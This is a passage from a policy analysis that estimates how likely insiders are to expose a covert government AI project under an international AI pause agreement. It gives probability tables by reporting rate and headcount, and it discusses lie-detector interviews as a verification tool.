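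One of the scenario's authors replied that 100,000 hidden chips would give a government little advantage under Plan A, where everyone else has far more, but might matter a great deal after a shutdown. By 2040 the hidden project might have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times better while everyone else's stayed the same. The author was unsure how the contest would end. Another commenter doubted that fear of AI would stop governments from cheating, because each could still gain power over the other by building a stronger system than the treaty allowed. The first critic answered that countries sometimes keep their commitments anyway. The two disagree about how likely a covert project is in the first place, which analysts need to know to interpret a lack of reports.

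Other critics think chip counts will stop mattering. If researchers find a much more efficient way to train AI, a government could build a dangerous system on modest hardware, and the million-chip bound would be useless. Insiders would also be unlikely to expose such a program. Twenty researchers working for three years make 60 witting person-years, which gives a 0.6 percent chance of a report at the working rate of 1 in 10,000 per person-year.

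Plan A aims to slow progress in algorithms and let computing power grow instead, because ideas, unlike chips, spread to covert projects. But it also makes almost all AI research public, so a hidden team could copy much of the research it needed. If copying halved the research staff in the earlier 10,000-chip example, witting person-years would fall from about 600 to about 370.

Plan A has a weakness that doesn't involve secrecy. It allows extra compute in data centers barred from the most dangerous research. The AI researcher Tom Davidson calls this compute "dry tinder" because a government could quickly redirect it to that research if the agreement collapsed. Insiders could warn that a government was preparing to do this, but they would have very little time.

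### A worked estimate for three years

A covert government AI program that used 10,000 chips for three years would have about 200 witting insiders, based on the earlier headcount of about 600 witting person-years. A low estimate of 50 fits a program that diverts chips it already owns and leaves most research to AI systems. A high estimate of 1,000 fits a much larger program. A program with 500,000 chips might have about 800 witting insiders, four times as many for 50 times the chips, because a bigger computer doesn't need proportionally more researchers.

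For an open society, the estimate uses the full range of reporting rates, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. For a closed state firmly in power, it keeps the rate at 1 in 10,000 and varies only the regime multiplier, from 0.02 to 2 around a central value of 0.2. It does not deduct anything further for reports that nobody believed.

| Type of government | Assumption | Reports per 100,000 insider-years | 50 insiders | 200 insiders | 1,000 insiders |
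|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Low rate | 1 | 0.15% | 0.6% | 3% |
| Open | Working rate | 10 | 1.5% | 6% | 26% |
| Open | High rate | 100 | 14% | 45% | 95% |
| Closed | Multiplier 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Closed | Multiplier 0.2 | 2 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 6% |
| Closed | Multiplier 2 | 20 | 3% | 11% | 45% |

The central estimate for a closed state is a 1.2 percent chance of a report within three years. If each order of magnitude within the ranges for headcount and rate is equally likely, the average chance is about 4 percent in a closed state and 15 percent in an open one.

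The next table starts from the central closed-state estimate and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Low value | High value | Chance at low value | Chance at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100,000 insider-years | 0.2 | 20 | 0.1% | 11% |
| Witting insiders | 50 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 6% |
| Length of program | 1 year | 10 years | 0.4% | 4% |

The estimate depends most on the reporting rate, which ranges over a factor of 100, compared with 20 for the headcount. When both vary, the reporting rate accounts for about 70 percent of the variance in the logarithm of the expected number of reports, so learning the exact headcount would leave most of the uncertainty.

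It is hard to say where AI researchers fall within that range. Many are unusually worried about their own field. Hamamoto reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. A secret US program that recruited from the same companies would probably face a rate towards the top of the range. If its 200 witting insiders behaved like the private employees surveyed in 2011, of whom about 13 in 1,000 reported misconduct only to outsiders, there would be a 93 percent chance that at least one of them would do the same.

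But signing a public letter with 1,000 colleagues is much safer than exposing a state secret. A government could also use the list of signers to decide whom not to hire. A program that drew its staff from military laboratories would employ few of the signers, and would probably face a rate closer to the bottom of the range.

### Comparison with the published figures

The reader who put the chance of discovery above 70 percent gave a much higher estimate than the table does. A closed-state program with 1,000 witting insiders would have a 70 percent chance of being exposed by insiders alone within three years only if the reporting rate were 20 times the central estimate. With 200 insiders, it would have to be 100 times the central estimate.

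Part of the difference is time, since the critic was considering a pause that might last for generations. Over 30 years, 1,000 insiders at the central rate give a 45 percent chance of a report, or about 62 percent with a 5 percent chance each year of a political crisis like those in Iraq and the Soviet Union. The critic was also thinking of espionage in general, including intercepted messages and stolen documents. If insiders have only a 4 percent chance of exposing a three-year program, the other methods together would need about a 69 percent chance to bring the total to 70 percent. That may be realistic for a site with half a million chips, but it seems too high for a program in an old factory.

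The AI Futures Project's range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent measures how much compute China could divert, not how likely anyone is to notice, so it is compatible with a chance of a report but can't be compared with it directly. If the diversion had 1,000 witting insiders, the central closed-state rate gives a 2 percent chance of a report in the year before the deal. Insider reports would then do little to limit the amount diverted, and customs records and sales ledgers would matter much more. "Unambiguous evidence" is also a demanding standard, since a government could plausibly deny one smuggler's account of a truckload of chips, even though that account would count as a report.

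Over the decade that Alexander mentions, a closed-state program with 1,000 witting insiders has an 18 percent chance of being reported by one of them at the central rate, and a 28 percent chance on average if each order of magnitude in the rate is equally likely. The government would still be more likely than not to avoid a report from staff acting on conscience, but the risk is several times greater than in the first three years. It would also have to keep buying chips and replacing staff throughout.

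### Interviews and lie detectors

All these rates assume that insiders must come forward on their own. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* says that lie detectors and privacy-preserving AI audits could greatly change the prospects for covert projects. With a reliable lie detector, inspectors could ask people directly instead of waiting for a volunteer, and the staff interviews that Baker and colleagues propose would be much more effective.

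Suppose a country has 30,000 people with the skills to work on an advanced AI project, and 150 of them work on a secret one. If inspectors interview 600 of the 30,000 at random, they should meet about three project members and have a 95 percent chance of meeting at least one. That chance depends on how many people work on the project, and it doesn't require any of them to be brave enough to come forward.

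The test would also have to be very accurate. If it wrongly flagged 2 percent of honest people, those 600 interviews would produce about 12 false alarms alongside three real ones, and inspectors would have to investigate all 15. The government could also leave its secret researchers off the list of people to interview. Inspectors would need to build their own list from university records, publications and past employers, and ask what had happened to anyone missing from the government's list.
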